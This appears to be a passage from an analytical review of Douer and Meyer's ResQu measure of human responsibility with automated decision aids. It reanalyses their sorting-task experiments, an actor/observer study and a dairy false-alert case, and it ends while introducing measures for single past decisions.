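They could not have gained much by using the rectangles well, either. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best combined sensitivity that a person and a two-colour aid can reach. For each pair of sensitivities they varied the aid's threshold, gave the person the best cutoffs for that threshold, and kept the highest result. A simple formula fits their results closely:

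best combined d' ≈ √(d'_H² + d'_A² − 0.3 d'_H d'_A),

with H for the human and A for the aid. Two detectors with a d' of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. But a person with a d' of 1 who joins an aid with a d' of 2 raises the total only to about 2.06. The calculation assumes that the two make unrelated errors, so the real benefit would often be smaller still.

Douer and Meyer's paper misprints this formula, as it does the one for responsibility, by squaring both sensitivities in the last term. The misprinted version gives two detectors, each with a d' of 2.3, a combined d' of at most 1.5, lower than either alone. The correct version gives 3.0, the value reported in the paper.

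| Participant's d' | Aid's d' | Combined d': best | Combined d': observed | Distance between cutoffs: best | Distance between cutoffs: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Every pairing's sensitivity was roughly 10% to 15% below the best that the participant and aid could have achieved together. This shortfall made the pair less sensitive than the aid alone only when a less accurate participant used the good aid.

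This happened because the participants set their cutoffs too close to the midpoint. On average, they set them one standard deviation either side of it, when the best positions were 1.95 either side. Someone with a d' of 1 and the participants' average cutoffs would overrule the good aid on about 97 items in 1,000. About 39 of these overrides would correct a mistake by the aid, and about 58 would replace a correct classification with a wrong one. With the best cutoffs, the same person would overrule it on only 16 items, and 9 of those overrides would be corrections. The additional overrides are for items whose length is evidence against the aid's classification, but too weak to justify overruling it.

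This is over-intervention as defined earlier, and it also accounts for the measured responsibility. The cutoffs of plus and minus one give a ResQu value of about 46%, the same as the participants' average.

Participants lost little by intervening compared with what they gained from having the aid. With a threshold halfway between the curves, a d' of 2.0 corresponds to about 84% correct decisions. The aid alone made 87.5% correct, and a participant alone would have made about 69%. Participants therefore got about 15 more items in 100 right than they would have alone. By intervening, they got three or four fewer right than the aid did, and how much that matters depends on what the items are.

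### Distrust of the aid or poor use of one's own evidence

Combined sensitivity can be low because the person gives the aid too little or too much weight, or because they make poor use of their own evidence. The distance between the cutoffs helps to separate these causes because it reflects the weight given to the aid.

The second cause is clearest among the more accurate participants with the poor aid. Their cutoffs were 0.7 apart, exactly as they should have been, so they gave the aid the right weight. Yet their combined sensitivity was 2.1, below even the 2.3 they should have reached with no aid, so the loss must have come from how they handled the rectangles. One likely reason is that the d' of 2.3 describes the lengths themselves, and people who misjudge lengths slightly, or whose cutoffs drift from one item to the next, will have a lower sensitivity.

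For less accurate participants with the good aid, combined sensitivity dropped from 2.3 to 2.0 mainly because they gave the light too little weight. Their cutoffs were only about half as far apart as they should have been. A person who set those cutoffs but otherwise used the lengths perfectly would reach a combined sensitivity of about 2.1. The cutoffs therefore explain roughly two-thirds of the drop, although the figures are rounded.

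The raw distances between the cutoffs make the two groups look more different than they were. Meyer and Kuchar propose a better measure of trust, which compares the observed shift in ln β, the logarithm of the response criterion, with the optimal shift. The optimal shift depends only on the aid, so it is the same for both groups. The observed shift is the distance between the cutoffs multiplied by the participant's d'. By this measure, less accurate participants gave the good aid about 50% of the weight it deserved, and more accurate participants about 65%. For the poor aid, the figures are about 75% and 100%.

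Both groups therefore underused the good aid, and the less accurate participants did so only somewhat more. The less accurate participants' measured responsibility was much further from the optimum partly because their optimum was so low, at 12%. Even if they had given the aid 65% of its proper weight, as the more accurate participants did, their responsibility would have been about 34%.

Douer and Meyer attribute the anomaly to the less accurate participants overestimating their own abilities. The cutoffs are compatible with this explanation, because they would have been correct for a person with a d' of about 1.95, who can classify 83% of items correctly without help, compared with 69% for a person with a d' of 1. But they would also have been correct for a person with a d' of 1 who believed that the aid was right about 73% of the time, instead of 87.5%. The cutoffs alone are therefore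 not enough to tell which belief a participant held.

The questionnaire answers fit overconfidence slightly better. Across both groups, participants rated the good aid's ability to detect defects at 5.4 on average, and less accurate participants rated their own ability at 4.5. They seem to have known that the aid was better than they were, which fits someone who believes they are right 83% of the time and the aid a little more often better than someone who thinks the aid is hardly better than they are. This is weak evidence, because the ratings are not percentages.

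A third explanation, which requires neither distrust nor overconfidence, is that people adjust too little to changed conditions. Meyer and Kuchar review a long series of experiments, many of them without an aid, in which people moved their cutoffs too little when defects became more common or errors more costly, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta". In studies with aids, people gave too little weight to good aids but kept responding to aids whose lights had no relation to the truth. Someone who simply distrusted machines would have ignored the worthless aids. Insufficient adjustment explains both errors, because people settle on a moderate response to the light and don't change it enough when the aid is excellent or useless.

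Douer and Meyer's experiments did not include a worthless aid, so they cannot show whether operators underestimate an aid or adjust too little even to facts they know. If operators underestimate the aid, telling them how accurate it is may be enough. If they adjust too little, they may need practice with the correct cutoffs or a display that combines the evidence for them.

Douer and Meyer also suggest that people who feel, correctly, that they make little difference may intervene more to have a meaningful role, a motive unrelated to judging accuracy. The less accurate participants did feel least responsible with the good aid (see their ratings below), but the questionnaire had no question about why they overruled it.

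### Random responses, short blocks and learning

Random choices raise a ResQu value, as with the coin-tosser, so careless participants could have raised the average without trusting the aid any less. Someone who normally used the best cutoffs but pressed a button at random on one item in six would have a measured responsibility of about 46%. Their estimated cutoffs would be about plus and minus 1.2, closer together than the best ones. Both figures would be similar to those of someone who distrusted the aid.

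Combined sensitivity distinguishes them better. Random presses on one item in six would lower it to about 1.8, because a random press uses no evidence. Cutoffs that are too close together would lower it to 2.1. The observed value of 2.0 is between the two but closer to 2.1, so inconsistency may have contributed to the anomaly but is unlikely to explain most of it.

The small number of decisions is another possible source of error. Participants worked in blocks of 50 items, and Douer and Meyer do not state which blocks they used to calculate the entropies. A participant with the best cutoffs would overrule the good aid less than once per block on average, so a single block is too short to estimate reliably how often they do it. In nearly half of such blocks, the participant would never overrule the aid and would score 0%.

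The error is in the wrong direction to explain the anomaly. Entropy calculated from a small sample tends to be too low, because rare choices often fail to occur. Over many blocks of 50, the perfect participant would average about 9%, not 12%, and the participants' 46% is probably also too low, by about two points. Chance isn't a plausible explanation either. A perfect participant would have to overrule the aid about five times in a block to score around 46%, which would happen in roughly one block in 700. Chance is even less likely to explain the published figure, because it is an average over a whole group.

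Learning is harder to rule out. If participants often overruled the aid at first and gradually came to rely on it, data from the whole session would overstate their responsibility at the end. Separate results for each block would show whether the gap shrank. The order in which participants used the two aids made no significant difference, but this does not rule out learning, because they had to learn how good each aid was in either order.

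### A good aid with different priorities

The second experiment tested the prediction that a mismatched threshold would make people rely less on an excellent aid. It also repeated the anomalous condition with new participants, 30 students at Tel Aviv University, 25 of them from the engineering faculty. All did the harder version of the task, with a d' of 1, and worked with two aids, each with a d' of 2.3.

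One aid had the same response criterion as before. The other was the mismatched aid from the previous section. It had a criterion of 0.03 and showed a red light for about four in five items.

| | Matching criterion | Different criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical responsibility | 12% | 73% |
| Measured responsibility | 43% | 85% |
| Combined d', best and observed | 2.3 and 2.0 | 1.4 and 1.0 |
| Cutoff after a red light, best and observed | −1.95 and −1 | −0.4 and −0.1 |
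| Cutoff after a green light, best and observed | 1.95 and 1 | 4.6 and 0.6 |
| Rating of the aid's ability | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Rating of own ability | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Rating of own responsibility | 2.3 | 4.2 |

As predicted, participants took about twice the share of responsibility with the mismatched aid as with the matching one, though the two aids were equally sensitive. The anomaly also recurred. Measured responsibility with the matching aid was 43%, close to the first experiment's 46%, and the combined sensitivity and the distance between the cutoffs were the same as before. The anomaly is therefore very unlikely to be an accident of sampling, although the replication used the same task and similar students.

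The 43% average combines people who behaved quite differently. Douer and Meyer report 0.04 as its standard deviation, but their other statistics make sense only if this is the standard error of the mean, which would put the standard deviation between participants at about 22 percentage points. Some participants probably followed the aid nearly all the time while others relied largely on their own judgment, and advice to rely on the aid more would help only the second group.

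For the mismatched aid, the measured 85% was fairly close to the predicted 73%, even though participants made a serious mistake. They handled the red light almost perfectly but treated the green light as if it meant very little, when it was nearly conclusive. With their average cutoff of 0.6, a person would reject about one in seven green-light items, although fewer than one in 100 green-light items were defective. The combined sensitivity of 1.0 was no higher than participants should have reached without the aid.

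The mistake affects the ResQu value only slightly. One reason, which Douer and Meyer give, is that the green light came on for only a fifth of the items, which affects the measure but not the distance between the cutoffs. The other is that hardly any items are long enough for the exact position of such a high cutoff to matter. Moving it from 4.6 to 3 would change fewer than one decision in 1,000 under a green light. The cutoff's position therefore exaggerates the error, but the error barely shows in the overall ResQu value, so an investigator would have to examine the decisions after each colour separately.

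Over all six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between theoretical and average measured responsibility was 0.98. Douer and Meyer take this as evidence that the model describes behaviour as well as prescribing it. A correlation, however, shows only that the two sets of values lie close to a straight line, and here the line is far from equality. It is roughly

measured responsibility = 37% + 0.58 × theoretical responsibility,

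and it passes within six points of every average. On this line the results for less accurate participants with the good aid are not exceptions. Participants' shares varied only about 60% as much as they should have, and the difference is greatest where the theoretical share is lowest.

Six averages from one laboratory task are too few to support a general formula. But they do show that a low theoretical value, which good aids produce, is a poor predictor of how much people will intervene. Douer and Meyer advise designers to expect excessive intervention in such cases.

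### The same underuse in other tasks

Other researchers have found the same pattern without using the ResQu measure. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants performed a signal detection task with and without an aid. Task difficulty and the aid's reliability varied between participants. People with an aid always fell short of the best possible performance, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Douer and Meyer's anomalous condition had both of these features. The study's explanation, which is similar to "sluggish beta", is that people fail to increase their dependence on the aid as it improves or as their own task gets harder.

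Three experiments in the thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* compared participants' performance with several statistical models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgments. The aid, which was right 93% of the time, improved participants' decisions, but their performance was closest to the predictions of some of the least efficient models. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found similar inefficiency when people compared faces, and *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* extended the finding to simulated security screening.

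The underuse therefore also occurs with items other than rectangles and people other than students in Tel Aviv. These studies measure efficiency, though, and inefficient use of an aid leaves the pair worse off than the aid alone only when there is a large difference in ability between the person and the aid. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives a general reason why this can happen. Considering an aid's advice is counterproductive for people who cannot tell when the aid, or their own unaided judgment, is likely to be wrong.

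All of this evidence comes from simple tasks. Douer and Meyer's participants also received immediate feedback, which should have helped them learn how good the aid was. A bank employee who blocks a payment may never find out whether it was fraudulent, so they may have less chance to correct a mistaken view of the aid. But experienced staff often have information that the aid lacks, whereas participants could see only the rectangle.

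### How responsible the participants felt

Participants answered six questions about each aid. In two, they rated the aid's ability and their own. Three concerned their own responsibility, and two of these were worded so that a high score meant little responsibility. Douer and Meyer reversed the scores on those two and averaged the three answers into a score from 1 to 7. The last question was about another person using the same aid.

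In the first experiment, less accurate participants rated their responsibility at 4.3 with the poor aid and 2.5 with the good one. More accurate participants rated theirs at 4.9 and 3.9. The ratings rose and fell as the model predicts, and were lowest in the condition with the lowest theoretical value.

Douer and Meyer normalised the average ratings and the average measured responsibility to a common scale so that they could compare them. On that scale, the ratings were close to the measured values in the first experiment and identical to them in the second. Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their own contribution quite accurately.

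The identical values in the second experiment are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experiment had only two conditions. Standardising any two unequal numbers (subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation) always gives the same pair of values, one below zero and one equally far above it. If Douer and Meyer standardised each measure over these two conditions, the values were certain to match as long as participants gave the higher rating to the condition with the higher measured responsibility.

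The correlation across all six conditions, 0.94, is more informative. It supports the conclusion that people can tell when they contribute a lot and when they contribute a little. It is less clear whether they based this on what they had done, because the same six average ratings have a correlation of 0.98 with the theoretical values, which depend only on the task and the aid. Six points are too few to show that one correlation is higher than the other, but the ratings do not follow behaviour more closely than they follow the task and the aid.

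Douer and Meyer's mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third, supports the same conclusion. In the second experiment, changing the aid affected how responsible people felt, and about half of that effect seemed to pass through measured responsibility when this was the only intermediate variable. When Douer and Meyer added participants' ratings of the aid's ability and of their own, the three variables together accounted for 94% of the effect. About three-quarters of this portion passed through the aid's perceived ability, a little over a fifth through measured responsibility, and close to none through participants' perceived own ability. The aid's perceived ability was also the most important of these variables in the first experiment.

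On this account, participants who thought the aid was excellent concluded that they had contributed little, without keeping much track of how often they had overruled it. Less accurate participants with the good aid could therefore feel they contributed little even though they intervened far too often.

Participants' perceptions of the aids' ability were only partly correct. Both aids in the second experiment had the same sensitivity, yet participants rated the matched aid 5.9 and the mismatched one 3.6. The lower rating was reasonable from their point of view, because the mismatched aid's light was right for only about 61% of items. But they mistook a different threshold for poor detection. Staff are likely to make the same mistake and consider an aid incompetent when their organisation has set it to be very cautious.

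The analysis does not prove that the aid's perceived ability caused the feeling of responsibility. Participants gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, and someone who felt superfluous might have decided afterwards that the aid must be good. Measured responsibility is also noisy because each person made so few decisions, and this noise makes it look less influential in the comparison than it is.

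Two versions of the paper differ on whether people hold others more responsible than themselves. In the second experiment, participants rated the other person's responsibility at 4.0 with the matching aid and 5.2 with the mismatched one, compared with 2.3 and 4.2 for themselves. An early version treats this as a bias towards holding others more responsible. The later version normalises the ratings and reports that people judged others much as they judged themselves. But normalising removes any constant difference between the two sets of ratings, so the normalised ratings cannot rule one out.

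The wording may explain some of the difference. The question about the other person was whether the human "remains responsible for the classification process", which is easy to read as a question about duty. Participants who thought an inspector contributes little but still has to answer for the work could have given the other person a high rating without bias.

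## How operators, onlookers and managers judge the same work

In the sorting experiments, the students mainly rated their own responsibility. In a workplace, other people usually judge the operator, such as a supervisor investigating a loss or a colleague cleaning up after it, and they often did not see the decision. Two studies from Tel Aviv compared other people's judgments of responsibility with calculated values. In one, a second student sat behind the first and watched every decision. In the other, five employees of a cheese factory judged an operator who flushed a full tank of milk after a false alert. The operator's calculated responsibility was zero, but four of the five held him fully responsible.

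### One student decides while another watches

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, recruited 60 engineering undergraduates and formed 30 pairs, each with an "actor" and an "observer" chosen at random. The actor did the harder version of the sorting task (d' of 1), again making 100 decisions with a poor aid (d' of 1) and 100 with a good one (d' of 2.3). The observer sat behind the actor and could see the rectangle, the light, the actor's choice and the result. The two did not communicate, and after each set of 100 decisions they answered the same questions in different parts of the laboratory.

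The actors behaved almost exactly like the students in the earlier experiment, who had no observer, and again intervened far too often with the good aid. The published averages imply that they overruled it on about 15 items in 100, correcting a mistake on roughly 4 and introducing one on 10 or 11. They therefore got about 81% of items right, while always following the aid would have got 87.5% right.

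Three questions about responsibility covered how far "the human" used the aid's indications, whether the human relied more on these than on their own abilities, and whether the human could have done as well without the aid. Douer and Meyer again combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7. Other questions covered the abilities of the aid and the human. For the aid's ability, the table averages the pairs who started with the poor aid and those who started with the good one.

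| | Poor aid | Good aid |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical responsibility | 69% | 12% |
| Measured responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| Actor's responsibility, rated by actors | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Actor's responsibility, rated by observers | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Aid's ability, rated by actors | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Aid's ability, rated by observers | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Human's ability, rated by actors | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Human's ability, rated by observers | 4.4 | 4.2 |

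Actors and observers both thought the good aid was more capable than the poor one, and both thought the actor was less responsible when using the good aid. Averaged over the two aids, observers rated the actors' responsibility 0.15 points higher than the actors rated their own, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Actors and observers disagreed about how much the quality of the aid affected the actor's responsibility. Actors rated their own responsibility 2 points lower with the good aid than with the poor one, while observers rated it only 1.1 points lower. The difference between these two drops was statistically significant. At the end, both groups rated on a seven-step scale which aid the actor had relied on more. The actors said they had relied much more on the good aid, while the observers' average answer was only one step away from "no difference".

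### Whether the observers made an attribution error

Douer and Meyer expected observers to be biased against the actors. People tend to explain what others do by their character or abilities and give too little weight to their situation, which social psychologists call the "fundamental attribution error". An automated aid is a large part of its user's situation, so an observer who makes this error would attribute bad results to the worker and overlook what the aid contributed.

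This was expected mostly with the poor aid, because it leads to many mistakes and makes it hard to tell whose they are. But with the poor aid, observers rated the actors as slightly less responsible than the actors rated themselves. Douer and Meyer instead base their case for an attribution error on the ability ratings. Actors rated the poor aid below themselves, although the two were equally sensitive. Observers who saw the poor aid first rated it at 5.0, a little above the actors.

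Douer and Meyer infer from this that actors blamed the aid for the errors and that these observers blamed the actors. The answers are not enough to support this inference, because the observers' preference for the aid was not statistically significant (p = 0.17) and no one was asked what had caused the errors.

With the good aid, observers rated the actors as more responsible than the actors rated themselves. Douer and Meyer conclude that observers took too little account of what the aid could do, but the table suggests that observers gave the aid's ability about as much weight as the actors did and underestimated how far apart the two aids were. Observers rated the two aids' abilities only 1.2 points apart, while actors rated them about 2 points apart. The difference between the aids in responsibility ratings was smaller for observers by almost the same proportion.

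Observers had less reason than the actor to find out, since only the actor's choices earned points. They also had less information. When a long rectangle appeared with a red light and the actor rejected it, observers couldn't tell whether the actor had relied on the light or the length. They could count how often the actor agreed with the light, but the difference between the two aids was not striking. By the published averages, the actor agreed about 71 times in 100 with the poor aid and 85 times with the good one.

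Douer and Meyer suggest regularly showing users and observers how accurate the person and the system are, along with the person's measured responsibility. This should work well if observers have misjudged how good the aid is, but less well if they know how good it is and disregard it.

It is also unclear whether the observers were less accurate than the actors. If the 1-to-7 scale is converted to 0–100%, the actors' ratings fall from 58% with the poor aid to 25% with the good one, and the observers' ratings fall from 53% to 35%. Measured responsibility fell from 81% to 49%. The actors' ratings fell by almost the same amount as measured responsibility, but the observers' ratings were closer to the measured level with the good aid. The conversion is arbitrary, so this comparison cannot settle which group was more accurate. It does show that an observer's higher rating is not necessarily a bias,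 especially when the person observed intervenes a lot.

### A false alert in a dairy

Douer and colleagues chose one common fault for their study of the cheese factory. The factory, in Israel, has 30 large milk containers, and an operator and a shift supervisor run everything from one control room. A sensor on each container triggers an alert when the milk has run out. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent so it can take fresh milk.

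Occasionally a sensor short-circuits and signals "empty" when the container still holds milk. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk. The operator usually finds out about five minutes later, when green product starts to come off the production line. An operator who doubts an alert can check the container, but this means leaving the control room for about 15 minutes to climb a ladder and open the lid. The sensor physically cannot signal milk in an empty container.

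### Why the best operator always complies

Douer and colleagues calculated the sensors' accuracy from factory data. A container of milk lasts four hours on average and cleaning takes one, so each container goes through 4.8 cycles a day, with one true alert per cycle. Across all 30 containers, about one false alert occurs in a month of 27 working days. The control room therefore receives about 3,888 true alerts and one false alert a month, so 99.975% of alerts are true.

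There were no such data for the operators, so the calculation uses their own estimate that they could judge correctly nine times in ten whether a container was empty. They connect the pipes by hand whenever a container is refilled, so they have some memory of which ones should still hold milk.

An operator who thinks a container still holds milk is nearly always wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the operator's judgment lowers the probability that it is empty only from 99.975% to 99.775%. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs the factory 5,040 shekels on average, and an unnecessary check costs 750 shekels in lost production.

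| Operator's own impression | Chance that the container is empty | Expected cost of flushing at once | Expected cost of checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 99.997% | 0.14 shekels | 750 shekels |
| Still holds milk | 99.775% | 11 shekels | 748 shekels |

Flushing at once costs far less in both rows, so the best operator complies with every alert, even one that seems false, and does nothing when there is no alert. The sensor's signal therefore completely determines what the operator does, so H(X|Y) and the operator's theoretical responsibility are both zero.

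The result depends little on how accurate the operators think they are. With the same costs, they would have to be right more than 99.8% of the time before their doubts justified a check. If they were right 90% of the time and checked whenever they had doubts, they would make about 389 unnecessary checks a month. The delays would cost about 292,000 shekels, and the checks would save about 4,500 shekels' worth of milk and detergent.

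One weakness of the calculation is that it treats every doubt as equally reliable. An alert three hours after a refill gives little reason for doubt, because the milk lasts only four hours on average. An alert half an hour after a refill gives much more, and an operator who clearly remembers the refill may well have good enough reason to climb the ladder and check. The best operator would then overrule an alert on rare occasions. Checking could be right in a particular case even though the ResQu value would hardly change, since even an operator who caught every false alert would have a responsibility of less than 1%.

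### What five employees thought

Douer and colleagues gave three written scenarios to a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production-line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. Each person rated whether the operator in the scenario had acted properly, from 1 to 5, and how responsible the operator was for the losses, from 0% ("not responsible at all") to 100% ("fully responsible"). They also explained their answers.

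In the first scenario, an alert comes during a busy morning for a container that the shift supervisor filled half an hour earlier. The supervisor is away on another necessary task, and the operator complies at once, ruining 2,000 litres of milk. In the second, a tired operator complies with an alert for a container filled some hours earlier, and the factory loses 400 litres. In the third, an operator who thinks he filled the container only two hours earlier goes to check, finds it empty and delays production by 15 minutes.

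| Respondent | Full container flushed (10,000 shekels lost) | Partly filled container flushed (2,000 shekels lost) | Unnecessary check (750 shekels lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Low | Low | Low |
| Shift supervisor | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Chief financial officer | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Quality assurance manager | Full | Partial | Low |
| Production-line worker | Full | Full | Responsible |

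The control-room operator defended his counterpart in the first scenario, arguing that the alerts are very reliable and arrive many times a day. The supervisor answered that the operator could have called him back to consult. The chief financial officer and the quality assurance manager also objected that the operator had not consulted the supervisor. The production worker thought control-room operators are generally fully responsible for mistakes that stop the line and make extra work for others.

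Most of the five, by contrast, thought that the operator who made the unnecessary check had acted correctly, and the quality assurance manager said that she always prefers to check if there is any doubt. But this operator chose badly according to the calculation, unless his memory of the refill was unusually reliable. The managers also condemned the other operator's compliance, even though it was the better choice under the model.

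The study had only one person per job, so it cannot show that supervisors judge more harshly than production workers, or that the pattern exists in other dairies. Douer and colleagues themselves call the ratings anecdotal. They still report a systematic tendency to hold another person more responsible than oneself, but they base this on comparing one control-room operator with four other people, and even he was rating a fictional colleague rather than himself. The abstract of the later conference version, *Operator responsibility for outcomes* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2020), keeps the finding about managers but no longer mentions the fundamental attribution error.

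Although small, the study can show that the calculation is feasible with ordinary factory data and that people in one workplace can disagree radically about the same decision. The written explanations are probably its most useful evidence, because they give some idea of what each person was judging.

### Why opinions diverged more in the factory

The largest gap between actors and observers in the laboratory was 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, while the gap in the factory was between low and full responsibility. The studies differ in so many ways that no single cause can explain the difference in results, but some causes are more plausible than others.

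**Hindsight.** The employees learned that a decision had gone wrong before they read about it, and the false alert in the story was one of nearly 4,000 alerts in a month. The laboratory observers rated the actor after watching 100 decisions, most of them correct. Someone who sees only the failure cannot tell how often the same policy succeeds. *What about People's Own Responsibility?*, a chapter in a guide to human error, warns against accounts in which operators "should have done something else", because such accounts typically judge people's behaviour without explaining it. The supervisor's remark that the operator could have called him is one example.

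The size of the loss may have mattered too. Three of the employees were more lenient in the second scenario, where the loss was a fifth as large, but they said this was because the alert was also more believable. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to describe the same decision with different outcomes, including one in which the alert was true.

**Formal role.** The student actors had no job to lose, and the observers had no stake in their mistakes. In the dairy, the operator has a duty to choose the right response to an alert, with the supervisor's help. The supervisor shared responsibility for the control room and had filled the container himself, so it suited him if the fault was entirely the operator's. Production workers have to do the extra cleaning.

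Other research indicates that a person's assigned role affects how others judge them. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI system or robot more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found across three studies with 628 participants that people assigned blame according to who had violated a norm, whether that was a person or a machine. Three of the dairy's employees appealed to such a norm when they said the operator should have consulted the supervisor.

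**Attribution error** has some support as an explanation, but less than its name suggests. Across published studies, the expected difference between how people explain their own behaviour and how they explain the behaviour of others is about zero on average, after correcting for publication bias. The difference does appear for negative events, and all three dairy scenarios describe losses. That could help explain why the gap was larger in the factory than in the laboratory, where good and bad results were mixed.

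The employees did consider the situation, since three of the four outsiders changed their ratings when the time since the last refill changed. But the outsiders seem to have left out the reliability of the alerts, which only the control-room operator gave as a reason. People who don't work in the control room may not know how rare false alerts are. If so, the problem is ignorance of the system, as it probably was for the observers in the laboratory. Telling managers that one alert in 3,889 is false might then change their minds.

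**The meaning of "responsible".** The three laboratory questions were about how much the human used and needed the aid, and did not contain the word "responsible". The dairy questionnaire included a direct question about how responsible the operator was for the losses, which could mean causal responsibility, role responsibility or blame. Researchers also use the word in different ways. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, ties responsibility to the duty of completing a task and treats accountability, the obligation to justify a decision, as separate.

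The wording of the questions probably matters a good deal. Participants in the earlier sorting experiment rated another person 1 to 1.7 points above themselves, but only the question about the other person used the word "responsible". When actors and observers answered identical questions about contribution, the gap was no more than 0.6 points, and it reversed with the poor aid. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier participants rated an imagined person. Even so, a difference in meaning between the questions explains the earlier gap at least as well as a bias does.

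A better questionnaire would separate these meanings and ask about more than one party. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer separately. They also rated how aware the driver would be of the situation and whether the driver could take control successfully. Researchers can use these answers to check whether people who blame the driver also think the driver could have avoided the crash. The dairy staff rated only the operator, so nobody knows how much responsibility they would have given the sensor, the maintenance staff or the absent supervisor.

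### Whether a calculated zero makes the staff wrong

Douer and colleagues treat zero as the correct answer and the managers' judgments as departures from it. They write that the operator in the first scenario "objectively had zero causal responsibility" because he complied with the alert. But the ResQu value is an average over many decisions, and the scenario concerns one loss. A value of zero doesn't mean that pressing the button played no part in ruining this milk. The milk would have survived if the operator had checked the container.

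The calculated value of zero also does not rule out role responsibility, and answering alerts was the operator's job. If the staff were judging role responsibility, their ratings would not conflict with that value.

The three scenarios allow a rough test of this. The operator has the same duties in all of them, so someone judging only the role should give similar ratings throughout. The production worker fits this reading best, because he held the operator fully responsible for both ruined batches and explained his ratings by what control-room operators are responsible for in general. The supervisor and the two managers lowered their ratings when the alert was more plausible, so they were at least partly judging how reasonable the decision was.

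In the third scenario, some of the employees also distinguished responsibility from blame. They thought the operator had been right to check but still held him responsible for the delay. They were correct about causal responsibility, since the alert was true and the delay happened only because he checked instead of complying. The theoretical responsibility value of zero does not apply here because it describes an operator who always complies.

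The calculation does contradict the managers' judgment that the operator in the first scenario acted improperly by not consulting the supervisor, who knew that the container was full. A call would have saved 10,000 shekels on this alert. But the operator does not know in advance which alerts are false, so he would have to consult about every one, which would be very expensive. A false alert costs 5,040 shekels and occurs once in 3,889 alerts, so consulting could save at most about 1.30 shekels per alert. A delay costs 50 shekels a minute, so consulting about every alert would save money only if each consultation took less than two seconds.

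The managers would have a stronger case if the operator had a specific reason for doubt, such as having seen the supervisor fill the container, but the scenario includes none. It would make more sense to show the time of the last refill next to each alert, so that the operator has the supervisor's information without calling him. The people who design and run the control room would make that decision, and the questionnaire included no questions about their responsibility.

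The managers' judgments could also change how operators behave. The factory doesn't fine operators for flushing a full container, but Douer and colleagues note that the mistake damages their reputation with managers and production workers. An operator who sees colleagues condemned for trusting a false alert and excused for an unnecessary check has good reason to check more often, even though the extra checks cost the factory money. Douer and Meyer suggested that bank staff who fear for their standing may follow the aid too closely. In the dairy, the same fear would lead operators to intervene too often, because they get into trouble for complying with the aid.

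## Responsibility for a single past event

The dairy operator's calculated responsibility of zero described a policy that covered thousands of alerts, but his colleagues were judging one ruined tank of milk. Courts and accident investigators also usually judge single events. Douer and Meyer begin their 2023 paper on past events with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through a trader's unauthorised deals in London. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning and things go wrong, since many warning systems give many false alarms.

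They propose three measures for such inquiries, one for a series of decisions and two for a single decision. Researchers on counterfactual causation instead ask whether the outcome would have changed if the person had acted differently.

### A series of past decisions

For a series of decisions, Douer and Meyer use the same ratio as before, H(X|Y)/H(X), but take the probabilities from records of what happened. Suppose a bank's log covers 1,000 transactions. The anti-fraud system flagged 100 of them, and an employee blocked 60 of these and 9 of the 900 that the system passed. A 60:40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 1:99 split has 0.08, so H(X|Y) is 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.08, or 0.17 bits. The employee blocked 6.9% of all transactions, so H(X) is 0.36 bits and the employee's average responsibility is 0.17/0.36, or 47%.

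An investigator can calculate this without knowing which transactions were fraudulent. The calculation requires only a log of the system's output and the employee's action in each case, from a period when neither the system nor the employee's behavior changed much. Douer and Meyer report using only data from after participants in their laboratory experiments had stopped learning, which makes learning a less likely explanation for the students' excessive intervention.

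A single event has only one value for each variable, so there is no entropy to calculate. In some cases the person's responsibility is obvious without a calculation. For example, if a car brakes by itself in an emergency, the driver contributed nothing to the braking. Douer and Meyer designed their other two measures for events in which a person chose the action.

### The information behind one decision

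The measure of information compares three estimates of the probability that a case is a signal. One estimate uses only what the system showed (x_S), another uses only what the person observed (x_H), and the last combines both in the best possible way (x). The person's share is

Resp(x) = D(x, x_S) / [D(x, x_S) + D(x, x_H)].

D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that do not overlap. It can be written in terms of entropy:

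D(P, Q) = √[H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)],

where M is the average of P and Q. If the combined estimate is the same as the system's, the person's observation added nothing and the share is 0. If it is the same as the person's own estimate, the share is 1.

In Douer and Meyer's example, one case in five is a signal. The aid has a d' of 2.0, detects 69% of signals and gives a false alarm for 7% of noise. The person has a d' of 1.5. In one case, the aid reports a signal, but the person sees a value 1.5 standard deviations below the centre of the noise curve and classifies it as noise. The case is actually a signal, and the penalty for the mistake is 20 points.

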